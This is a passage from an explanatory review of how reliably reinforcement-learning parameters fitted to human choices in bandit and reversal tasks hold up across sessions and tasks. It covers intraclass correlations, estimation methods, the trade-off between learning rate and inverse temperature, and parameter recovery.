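# Reliability of reinforcement-learning parameters fitted to human choices, across sessions and tasks

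## What a fitted learning parameter is, and what would make it a trait

Reinforcement-learning models use simple mathematics to describe how people learn from gains and losses. Psychologists fit these models to a person's choices in a laboratory game to estimate a few numbers, called parameters, that summarize how the person learned. The two most common are the learning rate, which is how much a single outcome shifts the person's expectations, and the inverse temperature, which is how closely the person's choices follow those expectations.

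Many researchers treat these numbers as lasting facts about the person. In computational psychiatry, which applies such models to mental illness, researchers hope that a learning rate can serve as a "phenotype", a measurable characteristic that would help with diagnosis and treatment (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023, *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*). Ordinary research habits rest on the same idea, according to Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. Anyone who compares the learning rates from two studies assumes that both studies measured the same thing, even if they would reject that assumption when asked.

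If a person's learning rate were as stable as a personality score, an assistant could measure it once and use it to interpret that person's later choices. Someone who drops a restaurant after one bad meal may care a great deal about food, or may give the latest experience a lot of weight. Knowing their learning rate would help the assistant tell which explanation is right. If the rate changes from week to week, or from one game to the next, it wouldn't help and might well mislead.

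### The tasks

The usual game is a bandit task, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In Schaaf and colleagues' version, a player sees two pictures of everyday objects, picks one, and finds out whether the choice won a dollar or nothing. Each game dollar was worth five cents of real payment. In one pair, one picture wins on 80 per cent of trials and the other on 20 per cent. In a harder pair, the odds are 70 and 30 per cent. In other blocks, the player loses either a dollar or nothing. Nobody tells the player the odds, and each pair appears only 20 times, for 160 trials in all.

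In a reversal task, the better option changes without warning. Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022), in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, compare this to a canteen whose lunches are fantastic until the chef changes. Their participants chose between two cards, one with an 80 per cent chance of winning ten cents and the other with an 80 per cent chance of losing ten cents. The odds stayed the same for the first 55 trials, then swapped between the cards five times in the remaining 105.

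Reversal tasks vary considerably. Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, used odds of 75 to 25 and swapped them nine times in 150 trials. Schaaf and colleagues triggered some reversals when the player had made seven good choices in the last ten trials.

Each game yields a list of choices and outcomes. A researcher can summarise the list without a model, for instance by counting how often the player repeats a choice that has just won. A reinforcement-learning model describes a procedure by which the player could have made those choices.

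### The model, worked by hand

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give the standard procedure in two steps. The player holds an expected value, Q, for each option, and both values start at zero. After choosing an option and receiving an outcome r, the player revises the value of that option:

Q(t+1) = Q(t) + α(r − Q(t))

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the outcome received minus the outcome expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error by which the expectation moves. The second step turns the two values into a probability of choosing the left-hand option:

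P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_left − Q_right)))

Here β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0, the player picks at random, whatever the options' values. As β grows, the player chooses the higher-valued option more consistently, even when the difference is small. Schaaf and colleagues write this parameter as τ, and *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* (2025) calls it value sensitivity.

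Suppose a player has α = 0.3 and β = 3, with a win coded as 1 and no win as 0. The player tries left and wins, tries left again and gets nothing, then switches to right and wins.

| Trial | P(left) before the choice | Choice | Outcome | Prediction error | Q_left afterwards | Q_right afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | .50 | left | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | .71 | left | 0 | −0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
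| 3 | .65 | right | 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Going into the fourth trial, the probability of choosing left is .43. A player with the same history and a learning rate of 0.6 would choose left with probability .25, because the recent win on the right counts for more. With the original learning rate and a β of only 1, the probability would be .48. To fit the model, a researcher works backwards from the choices and outcomes, searching for the α and β that would have made those choices likely.

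The learning rate also works as a measure of memory. After several choices of the same option, the latest outcome carries weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. With α = 0.3 the weights are .30, .21 and .147. With α = 1 the player remembers only the last outcome.

Unlike the learning rate, the inverse temperature depends on how the researcher codes the payoffs. If a win is scored as 100 instead of 1, every Q becomes a hundred times larger, so β must become a hundred times smaller to describe the same behaviour. For this reason, some researchers drop β and put an outcome sensitivity, ρ, into the learning step, so that the prediction error becomes ρr − Q. In the simple model with starting values of zero, the two versions predict exactly the same choices. Waltmann and colleagues fitted both because the versions can behave differently during estimation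 and their predictions can differ in more complicated models.

Most published models are more complicated. A common extension gives the player one learning rate for gains and another for losses. Another extension, called double updating, also changes the value of the option not taken. If the chosen card lost, the other would presumably have won, so its value rises. A further parameter, κ, can make this second update weaker than the first. Each addition may describe the player better, but it also adds a number to estimate from the same 160 or so choices.

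### Three demands on a trait

Calling a learning rate a trait involves at least three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

One requirement for a trait is that people keep the same rank order when they repeat the task. If Anna learned faster than Ben in March, she should learn faster than Ben in April. This is test–retest reliability in the narrow sense, and it is enough for studying whether fast learners report more anxiety.

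A stricter claim is that people keep the same values. Suppose practice makes everyone's choices less noisy, so that each player's β rises by 2. Every value has then changed, even though the players are still in the same order. Shifts like this would matter to a clinician who wants to know whether a treatment changed a patient's learning rate, and to anyone who plans to use today's estimate in a formula next month.

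The third claim, cross-task stability, is that the order holds in a different task. A person might play the card game the same way every month but play another game differently. Eckstein and colleagues require more, calling a parameter "generalizable" only if a person would get the same values whatever the task or model. That looks too strict for β, because its size depends on how payoffs are coded. Keeping the same order is a fairer test. An assistant would need at least that much stability, because the choices it would have to interpret do not come from bandit tasks.

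### Correlation and the intraclass correlation

Pearson's correlation, r, is the covariance of the scores from two sessions divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope or position. If three players have β values of 1, 2 and 3 in one session and 3, 4 and 5 in the next, r is 1. If the second set is 2, 4 and 6, r is also 1. So r can be 1 even when everyone's values change a lot between sessions.

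The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from the variance in the scores and asks what share of it comes from lasting differences between people. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, separate two forms that matter for retesting:

Consistency ICC = between-person variance / (between-person variance + error variance)

Agreement ICC = between-person variance / (between-person variance + session variance + error variance)

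Session variance comes from shifts that affect everyone alike, such as a general practice effect. Error variance is the remaining variation, where some people's estimates rise and others' fall. If the variance is 4 between people, 1 between sessions and 5 in error, the consistency ICC is 4/(4 + 5), or .44, and the agreement ICC is 4/(4 + 1 + 5), or .40.

If the three players' scores all rise by 2, the consistency ICC is 1, the same as r, but the agreement ICC is only .33. If their scores double instead, the consistency ICC is .80 and the agreement ICC is .46.

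Papers often refer to these forms by code, but the codes cause confusion, so it is safer to check the formula. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ICC(3,1) as a consistency measure and recommends the agreement form for retest studies. Schaaf and colleagues report ICC(3,1) but describe it as a measure of agreement. Waltmann and colleagues report ICC(A,1), which is another code for the agreement form.

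With an ICC of .44, a single measurement is typically off by more than people differ from the average. In the example above, the standard deviation between people is 2 (the square root of 4), while the typical error in one person's score is about 2.2 (the square root of 5). If the scores follow a bell curve, two players picked at random will keep their order on retest about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

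Low reliability also weakens the observed correlation between the parameter and any other measure. Zorowitz and Niv (2023), in *Improving the reliability of cognitive task measures*, give the classical formula, in which the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With a reliability of .44 for the learning rate and .80 for a symptom questionnaire, a true correlation of .50 would appear as roughly .30, which a study could easily miss.

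### Why an ICC can be low

Waltmann and colleagues name three possible sources of poor reliability: people may really change, the measurement may lack precision, or people may differ too little for the task to distinguish them. All three can produce the same reliability coefficient. For example, a good measure with a variance of 4 between people and 1 from measurement noise could become equally unreliable in any of these three ways.

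| Case | Lasting differences between people | Real change within individuals | Measurement noise | Consistency ICC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 4 | 0 | 1 | .80 |
| People differ little | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | .44 |
| People change | 4 | 4 | 1 | .44 |
| Measurement is noisy | 4 | 0 | 5 | .44 |

The remedy for low reliability depends on its cause. If the measure is noisy, the researcher needs more trials or a better estimation method. If people differ little from one another, the researcher needs a harder task or a more varied sample. If people really change over time, better measurement won't help, because there is no lasting trait of the expected size to find.

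Williams and colleagues recommend reporting the variance components alongside the ICC, because the ratio alone doesn't show which component is responsible for its value. Reporting them would show when people differ little, but would help much less in identifying the other two cases. With one estimate per person per session, the session term captures only the change that everyone shares. If one player speeds up and another slows down, both changes are counted in the error term along with measurement noise. Liljequist and colleagues make the same point about medical measurements, where the "error" may include a real physiological fluctuation on the day. Distinguishing change from noise requires further evidence, such as the consistency of a person's play within a single session, or a simulation in which the true parameters are known to stay fixed.

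### The reliability paradox

Low variation between people is a particular problem for tasks that psychologists borrow from the laboratory. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) tested people twice on seven well-known tasks, three weeks apart. All seven tasks had long produced the expected effect consistently across groups, but many ranked individuals poorly.

In the flanker task, for example, a person reports the direction of a central arrow while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. Nearly everyone is slower when the arrows conflict, and researchers use the size of that slowing to measure self-control. In the first study, reaction times in the two conditions had ICCs of .74 and .66, but the difference between them had an ICC of only .40. The difference had a smaller error than either condition, about 15 milliseconds compared with 24 and 32.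 Its ICC was lower because subtracting one condition from the other removed most of what set people apart, their general speed, and left an effect of similar size in everyone.

Experimenters want an effect that hardly varies between people, because variation between people is in the denominator of the statistical test, and keeping it low makes the effect easy to detect with a small sample. But the same variation is in the numerator of the ICC, so keeping it low also lowers the ICC. A bandit task should have this problem to the extent that its players learn in similar ways. The tasks now used to measure individuals come largely from this experimental tradition.

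Hedge and colleagues held that tasks with poor retest reliability could still be used to compare groups, provided the groups differ enough. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) objects that poor reliability shrinks group differences too. These positions seem largely compatible. Noise widens the spread within each group, which makes a given difference between groups look smaller, but a large enough difference will still be detectable.

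The paradox also doesn't always hold. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) reports reliable individual differences from a modified flanker task in under 100 trials, where Hedge and colleagues had used 720. Zorowitz and Niv describe a similarly improved version of the beads task, in which people decide how much evidence to see before guessing which jar some beads came from. Participants had noticed that the same sequence was repeating, and reliability rose from .62 to .84 once the researchers added distractor sequences. A poor ICC may therefore be specific to one version of a task.

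### How high is high enough

Retest studies show roughly how stable a personality score is. Schaaf and colleagues gave their players a 20-item personality questionnaire twice, five weeks apart, and the ICCs for its five scales ranged from .67 to .93. A ten-item version of the Raven test, a standard measure of reasoning, had an ICC of .60. Hedge and colleagues found ICCs of .70 to .91 for the scales of an impulsivity questionnaire. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (2019), which used a much larger battery, reports an average of .80 for questionnaires and .45 for behavioural tasks. However, the questionnaire average uses a form of the ICC for averaged scores, which gives higher values than the single-score form.

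Questionnaires are a demanding comparison because their designers try to measure stable traits and exclude the effects of daily mood. They are still the right comparison for anyone who wants to use a learning rate to measure a stable trait. Zorowitz and Niv put the conventional minimum reliability for research on individual differences at .7 to .8.

The verbal labels are less useful because different scales label the same number differently. Koo and Li call an ICC below .5 poor, .5 to .75 moderate, .75 to .9 good, and above .9 excellent. Waltmann and colleagues follow Domenic Cicchetti, who calls .40 to .59 fair, .60 to .74 good, and .75 upwards excellent.

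| ICC | Koo and Li | Cicchetti | Chance that two random people keep their order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .45 | poor | fair | 65% |
| .60 | moderate | good | 70% |
| .76 | good | excellent | 77% |

Researchers use labels for reliability inconsistently, even within a single paper. Schaaf and colleagues adopt Koo and Li's scale but describe the Raven test's reliability of .60 as "good", when the scale classes it as moderate. Two teams can also find similar reliability but appear to disagree because they label it differently.

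Koo and Li add that the label should be based on the confidence interval, not the single estimate. The flanker effect's estimate of .40 came from 47 people and had an interval from .12 to .61, which runs from poor to moderate on their scale and from poor to good on Cicchetti's. Retest studies of learning parameters are often no larger. Schaaf and colleagues had 47 players with usable data in both sessions of their reversal task, and Waltmann and colleagues had 38.

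## How choices become parameter estimates, and why learning rate and choice noise are hard to separate

### From choices to a likelihood

The player in the worked example chose left, left, then right. With α = 0.3 and β = 3, the model gives those choices probabilities of .50, .71 and .35. The product of the three, .124, is the probability of the whole sequence under those parameter values and is called their likelihood. It is slightly lower than the .125 that random guessing would give, even though these were the player's true values.

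A researcher who doesn't know the learning rate and β tries different values. With β still at 3, a learning rate of 0.6 gives a likelihood of .140, and a rate of 1 gives .238. Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the pair of values with the highest likelihood.

In practice the software works with logarithms, as Lockwood and Klein-Flügge explain in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* (2020). The product of 200 probabilities is so small that a computer loses precision, so the program adds their logarithms instead. It also reverses the sign, because most search routines look for a minimum. In the example the three choices contribute 0.69, 0.34 and 1.06, a total of 2.09, and a lower total means a better fit. Choices to which the model gave a low probability add the most to the total, so a choice with only a 2 per cent chance would add 3.9.

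The search starts from a guess at the parameter values and adjusts them to improve the fit. It can stop at values that fit better than any nearby but aren't the best overall, so Waltmann and colleagues ran theirs from ten random starting points, then repeated the whole procedure ten times.

The best-scoring values for these three choices are implausible, with α = 1 and β as high as the software allows. A player with these values would almost certainly repeat the first choice after it won and be indifferent after the miss. This brings the likelihood close to .25, the most this model can reach for the sequence. Estimates can also be extreme with more trials. In *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, Spektor and Kellen (2018) fitted the basic model to 166 people who had made about 100 choices each. The estimated learning rates clustered near 0 and near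 1, with few in between. The β estimates had a second peak at 50, the highest value the search allowed.

### Adding information from outside the person's choices

Researchers can keep estimates away from the edges by adding a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the choices. They then maximise the log-likelihood plus the logarithm of the prior, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation.

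Waltmann and colleagues tried a weak prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10 on the scale log(α/(1 − α)), where the transformed learning rate can take any value. With β held at 3, that prior lowers the three-choice estimate from 1 to 0.86. A narrower prior centred on 0.3, which puts about two-thirds of people between 0.14 and 0.54, gives 0.30, and the true value is 0.3. Centring the same prior on 0.6 instead gives 0.65. Three choices contain almost no information, so the 0.30 estimate matches the true value because the prior was centred there.

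The source of the prior therefore matters. Gershman (2016), in *Empirical priors for reinforcement learning models*, proposed taking it from a separate dataset. As Spektor and Kellen describe the method, the researcher fits an earlier sample by maximum likelihood and uses the distribution of those estimates as the prior for new people. Other studies can then reuse the prior. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, reports an empirical prior of this kind on choice noise, with only upper and lower bounds on the learning rates.

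The alternative is to learn the prior from the same people whose parameters the researcher wants. Waltmann and colleagues did this by expectation–maximisation, which goes round a loop:

1. Start with a broad guess at how the parameters vary in the group.
2. Find each person's best values given that guess, and how uncertain they are.
3. Recalculate the group's mean and spread from those results.
4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

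This is a form of hierarchical fitting because it estimates the individual and group parameters together. A fully Bayesian version returns a distribution of parameter values for each person, which shows how many other values fit the choices nearly as well as the best one.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Pull on a noisy estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood | One person's choices | One best value per parameter | None |
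| Weak prior | One person's choices and a broad distribution | One best value per parameter | Slight, towards the middle of the prior |
| Empirical prior from another sample | One person's choices and the earlier estimates | One best value per parameter | Towards typical values in the earlier sample |
| Expectation–maximisation | Everyone's choices | One best value per person, and the group's mean and spread | Towards this group's mean |
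| Hierarchical Bayesian fitting | Everyone's choices and broad priors for the group | A distribution for each person and for the group | Towards this group's mean |

### What shrinkage does to a ranking

Hierarchical fitting pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. If the noise and the real differences between people both follow bell curves, the size of this shrinkage has a simple formula:

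Shrunken estimate = group mean + w × (individual estimate − group mean)

Here w is calculated in the same way as the consistency ICC. In the earlier example, the variance was 4 between people and 5 in error, so w is .44. If a person's estimated β is 8 and the group average is 4, the estimate moves to 5.8.

If w is the same for everyone, shrinkage makes people look more alike but doesn't change their ranking or the consistency ICC, because the real differences and the errors shrink by the same factor. The ranking changes only when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose Anna's estimate is 8 with an error variance of 1, and Ben's is 9 with an error variance of 20. Shrinkage moves Anna to 7.2 and Ben to 4.8, so Ben drops below Anna. This is usually an improvement, because Ben's high estimate was probably luck.

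Waltmann and colleagues found this pattern in their data, with error making up the largest share of the variance under maximum likelihood, a smaller share with the weak prior, and the smallest with expectation–maximisation. However, Ben's new estimate mostly reflects the group, and computing it requires data from a group. For a clinician with a single patient, Waltmann and colleagues suggest collecting a reference sample and taking the prior from it, which would work only if the patient resembles the sample.

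### The trade-off between learning rate and inverse temperature

More data from the same person would be better than a prior, but some data hardly help. Consider a slow, consistent learner with α = 0.2 and β = 5, and a fast, noisy learner with α = 0.5 and β = 2. Both start with values of zero, choose the left option and win. The left option is now worth α and the other is still worth 0, so the probability of choosing left again is

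P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

The probability of repeating the choice depends only on the product of the two parameters. That product is 1 for both people, so both repeat the choice with probability 73 per cent, and this choice does not help distinguish them.

After n wins in a row, the option is worth 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, and the two people start to differ, but slowly. The last column of the table gives the number of choices with the same history needed before the evidence would typically favour the right candidate by 20 to 1. It assumes that the person is the slow learner and that the researcher is considering only these two candidates.

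| What has just happened | Slow learner repeats | Fast learner repeats | Choices needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One win | 73% | 73% | No number is enough |
| Two wins | 86% | 82% | About 500 |
| Three wins | 92% | 85% | About 140 |
| Three wins, then no win | 88% | 71% | About 37 |

The surprise in the last row helps distinguish the two learners far more than another win would. After a miss, the fast learner cuts the option's value in half, while the slow learner cuts it by only a fifth. This is a good reason to use reversal tasks, which keep producing surprises. But a 160-trial session has only a limited number of them, and researchers fitting real data have to choose among all possible pairs of learning rate and choice noise, many of which are closer together than these two.

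The problem is worst for slow learners. When α is small, n wins raise the value to roughly nα, so for a given n the choice still depends almost entirely on the product αβ. After three wins, a player with α = 0.02 and β = 50 would repeat the choice 95.0 per cent of the time, compared with 94.5 per cent for a player with α = 0.05 and β = 20.

Spektor and Kellen call a model "sloppy" when a change in one parameter can largely make up for a change in another. They give an example from the Iowa gambling task, in which people choose repeatedly from decks of cards. Humphries and colleagues found two sets of parameter values that fitted one participant equally well. One described a person with a good memory who chose consistently, and the other a person with a poor memory who chose inconsistently and paid more attention to losses than to wins.

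A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues show this on a larger scale in *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models*. They fitted models to ten sets of human and animal choices using a standard search method and one borrowed from deep learning. The two methods found different parameter values that predicted the choices about equally well.

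The difficulty probably extends well beyond learning models. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, argue that it tends to arise whenever a model feeds subjective values into a probabilistic choice rule. Their examples come from risky choice, categorisation and memory, but the basic learning model also feeds values into such a rule. In their simulations, the correlated parameters made it harder to detect group differences and links with other measures.

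The learning rate may be estimated less accurately than the noise parameter. In simulations from *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), noisier choices biased the estimated learning rate. When the true rate was above 0.5, the average estimate barely changed with it and depended mostly on the amount of noise. Estimates of the noise parameter had negligible bias. This makes sense because choices that don't depend on the learned values can't show how those values changed.

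### Inverse temperature and outcome sensitivity

More trials can eventually separate α from β, but no number of trials can separate β from outcome sensitivity, ρ, in the basic model. Adding ρ has the same effect as recoding the payoffs on a different scale. It multiplies every Q by the same factor, so the choices depend only on the product βρ.

A player with β = 3 and ρ = 1 makes every choice with the same probability as a player with β = 1 and ρ = 3, whatever the sequence of outcomes, so no number of trials can distinguish them. The researcher has to fix one of the parameters, usually at 1, and the estimate of the other then reflects both. A high estimate could come from someone who cares a lot about each dollar (high ρ), or from someone who cares less but responds consistently to small differences in value (high β).

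Waltmann and colleagues suggest that using a sensitivity parameter, ρ, instead of an inverse temperature, β, reduces the overlap between choice noise and the learning rate. The two versions are equivalent in the basic model, so any benefit presumably comes from richer models. Their best-fitting model had separate sensitivities to wins and losses. It isn't equivalent to a model with separate inverse temperatures, because sensitivities act when the player learns and inverse temperatures act when the player chooses.

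### Treating the product as one parameter

In *Assessing the Potential of Computational Modeling in Clinical Science*, Hitchcock, Radulescu and colleagues found that α and β were highly correlated in their data, so they multiplied the two and used the product as a single parameter. Their players faced a harder bandit task, in which the options varied along several dimensions. Only one dimension determined the chance of reward, and it changed from game to game. The model's other parameter, decay, described how quickly players forgot what they had learned about options they didn't choose.

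The "retest" compared the first and second halves of one session, so it did not measure stability over days or weeks. One sample had 22 people who played 500 trials each, and the other had 54 who played about 1,400 each. In both, the product and the decay parameter were more reliable than two simple scores, accuracy and the number of games learned. In the larger sample, decay had an ICC of .68, compared with .16 for the better of the simple scores.

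That .68 depended largely on the amount of data. When Hitchcock and colleagues used only 10 to 12 games from each half, the ICC for decay fell to between .35 and .38. The reliability of the product improved much less as the number of games grew, and they left the reason for future work.

Measuring the product makes sense in this task because each game lasted 30 trials or fewer and then started afresh, so many choices came early, when the product matters most. But the product can't substitute for a learning rate, because the slow and fast learners in the table above have the same product and different learning rates.

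### When priors help and when they mislead

A prior keeps estimates from becoming extreme, but that doesn't remove the trade-off between α and β. Many pairs fit about equally well, and in plenty of them both values look ordinary. Spektor and Kellen raise this objection to Gershman's method, which gives each parameter its own prior and ignores how the parameters vary together. They also point out that a prior built from unreliable earlier estimates will carry the same errors into the next study.

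Spektor and Kellen compared maximum likelihood with the empirical prior on simulated players whose true parameter values they knew. Across four models, the squared correlation between true and estimated values ranged from .01 to .73, and neither method was consistently better. In the basic model, using a prior that didn't match the simulated population could change the squared correlation by as much as .10. In the most complex model, maximum likelihood was usually better. Spektor and Kellen then built a fully Bayesian version that allowed for correlations between parameters, but it did not reliably help when they tried it on a model of risky choice.

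Gershman had reported that empirical priors gave more reliable estimates and better predictions. Both results could be right, because moving an extreme estimate towards a common value can improve predictions without better capturing how that person differs from others. Spektor and Kellen raise this possibility themselves.

Some evidence favours priors. Schaaf and colleagues found that MAP estimation and hierarchical Bayesian fitting each made the parameters easier to identify in their bandit and reversal tasks. Spektor and Kellen accept that hierarchical fitting is useful when the task is informative but each person has made too few choices. It seems that priors remove noise well but do little to make up for information that the task never produced.

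A better task can improve parameter estimates about as much as a longer session. In Spektor and Kellen's simulations of the basic model, doubling the session from 100 to 200 trials raised the squared correlation between true and estimated values from .83 to .91 for the learning rate and from .52 to .62 for β. Showing players what the other option would have paid did about as well with only 100 trials (.90 and .64). Even 2,000 trials left β uncertain across about a third of its permitted range. However, that range went up to 50, and at such high values players choose the better option almost every time, so the exact value has little effect on their choices.

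Response times are another source of information. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* describes a model that uses both choices and response times. It showed a lower learning rate in patients with schizophrenia, which earlier models using only choices had not shown, even on the same dataset. The new model also predicted the patients' performance in a later test phase more accurately.

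### How extra parameters change the meaning of the learning rate

Papers that add parameters to the model usually keep the name "learning rate", but the quantity changes.

In the basic model, the learning rate α controls how fast and how erratically an option's value moves, but the value of an option that wins 80 per cent of the time always ends up fluctuating around .80. When gains and losses have separate learning rates, the rates also affect where the value settles. With a rate of 0.3 after a win and 0.1 after a miss, the same option's value settles around .92. With the rates swapped, it settles around .57. The two rates therefore describe optimism as well as speed. Each is also estimated from fewer trials, and the loss rate usually has fewer than the gain rate because healthy players win most of the time.

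Updating the unchosen option as well as the chosen one (double updating) shortens the memory that a given α implies. If a player with α = 0.3 chooses left once and then right five times, the basic model leaves the value of left unchanged over those five trials, so the first outcome keeps its full weight. With double updating, each of the five trials also changes the value of left, and the first outcome keeps only 17 per cent of its weight (0.7⁵). Double updating also increases the effect of the first outcome. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a first win raises the value of the chosen option by α and lowers the value of the other by α, so the gap between them is twice as wide as in the basic model. A player with α = 0.2 and β = 5 would then repeat the choice 88 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent.

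Forgetting has a related effect. When the values of unchosen options fade, recent outcomes matter more, even if α is low. A model without forgetting can fit the same behaviour with a higher α. Some of Spektor and Kellen's models include a "stickiness" parameter for people who simply tend to repeat their last choice. Without it, a low α can produce the same repetition, because the chosen option's value hardly falls after a miss, so the player tends to choose it again.

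The estimates also depend on what the model assumes about players' initial expectations. Spektor and Kellen found that estimates became much worse when they simulated players who started with expectations of 0.5 but fitted the choices as if they had started at 0, or the reverse.

Researchers usually choose the version that fits best after a penalty for complexity, but the number of learning rates in that version can depend on which models they compare. Waltmann and colleagues compared 24 models on the same 38 people. The best-fitting model with outcome sensitivities had one learning rate, while the best-fitting model with inverse temperatures had two, along with a parameter κ for weaker updating of the unchosen option. The first fitted best overall, but a team that had considered only models with inverse temperatures would have reported two learning rates for each person from the same choices.

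## Parameter recovery: what the standard check shows and what it misses

Parameter recovery tests a fitting method on simulated players, whose true parameter values are known, because nobody knows a real player's true learning rate. The researcher chooses the parameter values, has a computer play the task with them, and fits the model to the resulting choices as if they came from a person. If the estimates are far from the chosen values, there is little reason to trust the same task and fitting method with people.

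### The procedure

Wilson and Collins treat the check as a crucial part of any analysis that relies on a model. It runs as follows:

1. Choose parameter values for a set of simulated players, covering the range expected in real people.
2. Simulate each player's choices in the exact task, with the same number of trials, the same odds and the same rule for reversals. On each trial the program calculates the choice probabilities, picks an option at random according to them, draws an outcome and updates the values.
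3. Fit the model to the simulated choices with the same method used for the real data.
4. Plot the estimated values against the true ones and calculate their correlation.
5. Look for bias, such as estimates that are too high on average.
6. Correlate the estimates of different parameters with each other.

Step 5 is necessary because a correlation can miss bias, just as it can miss a change in everyone's values between sessions. If every estimated learning rate is exactly half the true one, the correlation between them is still 1.

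In step 6, researchers check for a trade-off between learning rate and choice noise, which can make the two estimates negatively correlated even if the true values were drawn independently. Wilson and Collins advise reporting any such trade-off so that readers don't mistake it for a fact about people. To plan a study, researchers can also simulate two groups with different learning rates and count how often their analysis detects the difference.

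In their example, Wilson and Collins simulated the basic model 1,000 times, with two options that won on 80 and 20 per cent of trials. Estimated and true values agreed fairly well. Estimates of β were most accurate when its true value was between 1 and 10, and learning rates were also harder to recover when β was outside that range. But each simulated player made 1,000 choices, more than six times as many as in Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task.

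Recovery can depend heavily on the number of trials. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* reports recovery correlations for a task in which a first choice leads to a second. With choices alone, the correlation for the first-stage learning rate was .54 with 200 trials, .68 with 1,000 and .92 with 5,000. Adding response times raised the 200-trial correlation to .68. The second-stage learning rate already reached .95 with 200 trials and choices alone, so good recovery of one learning rate does not guarantee good recovery of another, even within the same task and model.

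### Checking the model as well as its parameters

Parameter recovery assumes that the researcher has the right model, so researchers can use model recovery to test whether their analysis could identify the right one. They simulate choices from each candidate model, fit every candidate to every simulated dataset, and count how often the analysis selects the model that produced the choices.

Wilson and Collins did this with five models, ranging from random button-pressing to a learner who also tends to repeat recent choices. When the simulated choices were fairly noisy, the most complex model won on only 30 per cent of its own datasets. The random model won on all of its own datasets, but also on many from other models. When the random model won, there was therefore only a 54 per cent chance that it had produced the data, compared with 97 per cent when the most complex model won, assuming that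 all five models were equally likely to begin with. With less noise, the models were much easier to tell apart.

A model can also fit best in the comparison without behaving like the people it is supposed to describe. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), who simulated a reinforcement learner in a reversal task and fitted two wrong models to its choices. One model repeats recent choices and ignores outcomes, and the other stays after a win and switches after a loss. The repeating model fitted better because the learner's choices came in long runs, so the last few choices usually predicted the next. But the repeating model could never reverse when it had to generate its own choices, because outcomes had no effect on it.

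Wilson and Collins recommend simulating the winning model with its fitted values and comparing its behaviour with the participants'. A model can fail this check by performing better than the participants. In one of their examples, they fitted a model that learns separately about each cue to the choices of a simulated learner that couldn't see the cues. The model predicted the choices well, but when they simulated it with the fitted values, it outperformed the learner.

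Published studies increasingly report both parameter recovery and model recovery. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, for instance, reports parameter recovery correlations of .75 for the single parameter of one model and above .9 for every parameter of another. Model comparison identified the correct model in 101 and 104 of 120 simulated datasets, respectively.

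### Recovery in the bandit and reversal tasks

Schaaf and colleagues simulated 100 people for each of their two tasks, using parameter distributions from the first session of their real participants. For the bandit task, the true values averaged 5.25 for β, .70 for the gain learning rate and .25 for the loss learning rate. The table gives the correlations between true and estimated values for the model with two learning rates.

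| Task | Fitting method | β | Gain learning rate | Loss learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit | Maximum likelihood | .61 | .48 | .79 |
| Bandit | MAP, with a prior from the group | .83 | .61 | .87 |
| Bandit | Hierarchical Bayesian | .84 | .63 | .87 |
| Reversal | Maximum likelihood | .75 | .65 | .76 |
| Reversal | MAP, with a prior from the group | .90 | .74 | .86 |
| Reversal | Hierarchical Bayesian | .88 | .74 | .82 |

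Information from the group improved every correlation, and in the bandit task it improved the one for β most. The gain learning rate had the lowest correlation in every row. Low variation between the simulated people can't explain this in the bandit task, because their gain learning rates varied more than their loss learning rates (standard deviations of .23 and .16).

A more likely reason is that the gain rates were high. With β at 5.25 and starting values of zero, a player with a gain rate of .7 repeats a first winning choice 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.1 per cent for a player with a gain rate of .9. Detecting that difference takes many choices. High rates also recovered poorly in the simulations from *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, which used a different model, but rates between 0.1 and 0.3 recovered well if choices weren't too noisy.

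Some parameters barely recover. Schaaf and colleagues also tested a model with a parameter, κ, that weakens the update for the unchosen option. In the reversal task, κ had a recovery correlation of .08 with a MAP fit and about zero with a hierarchical fit. The two learning rates in the same model recovered well, with correlations of .79 or above.

A recovery correlation of .63 means that true differences account for only 40 per cent of the variance in the estimates. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, observe that even a correlation of .5 would have caused little concern in earlier research, because it counts as a large effect.

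### Two sessions from people who never change

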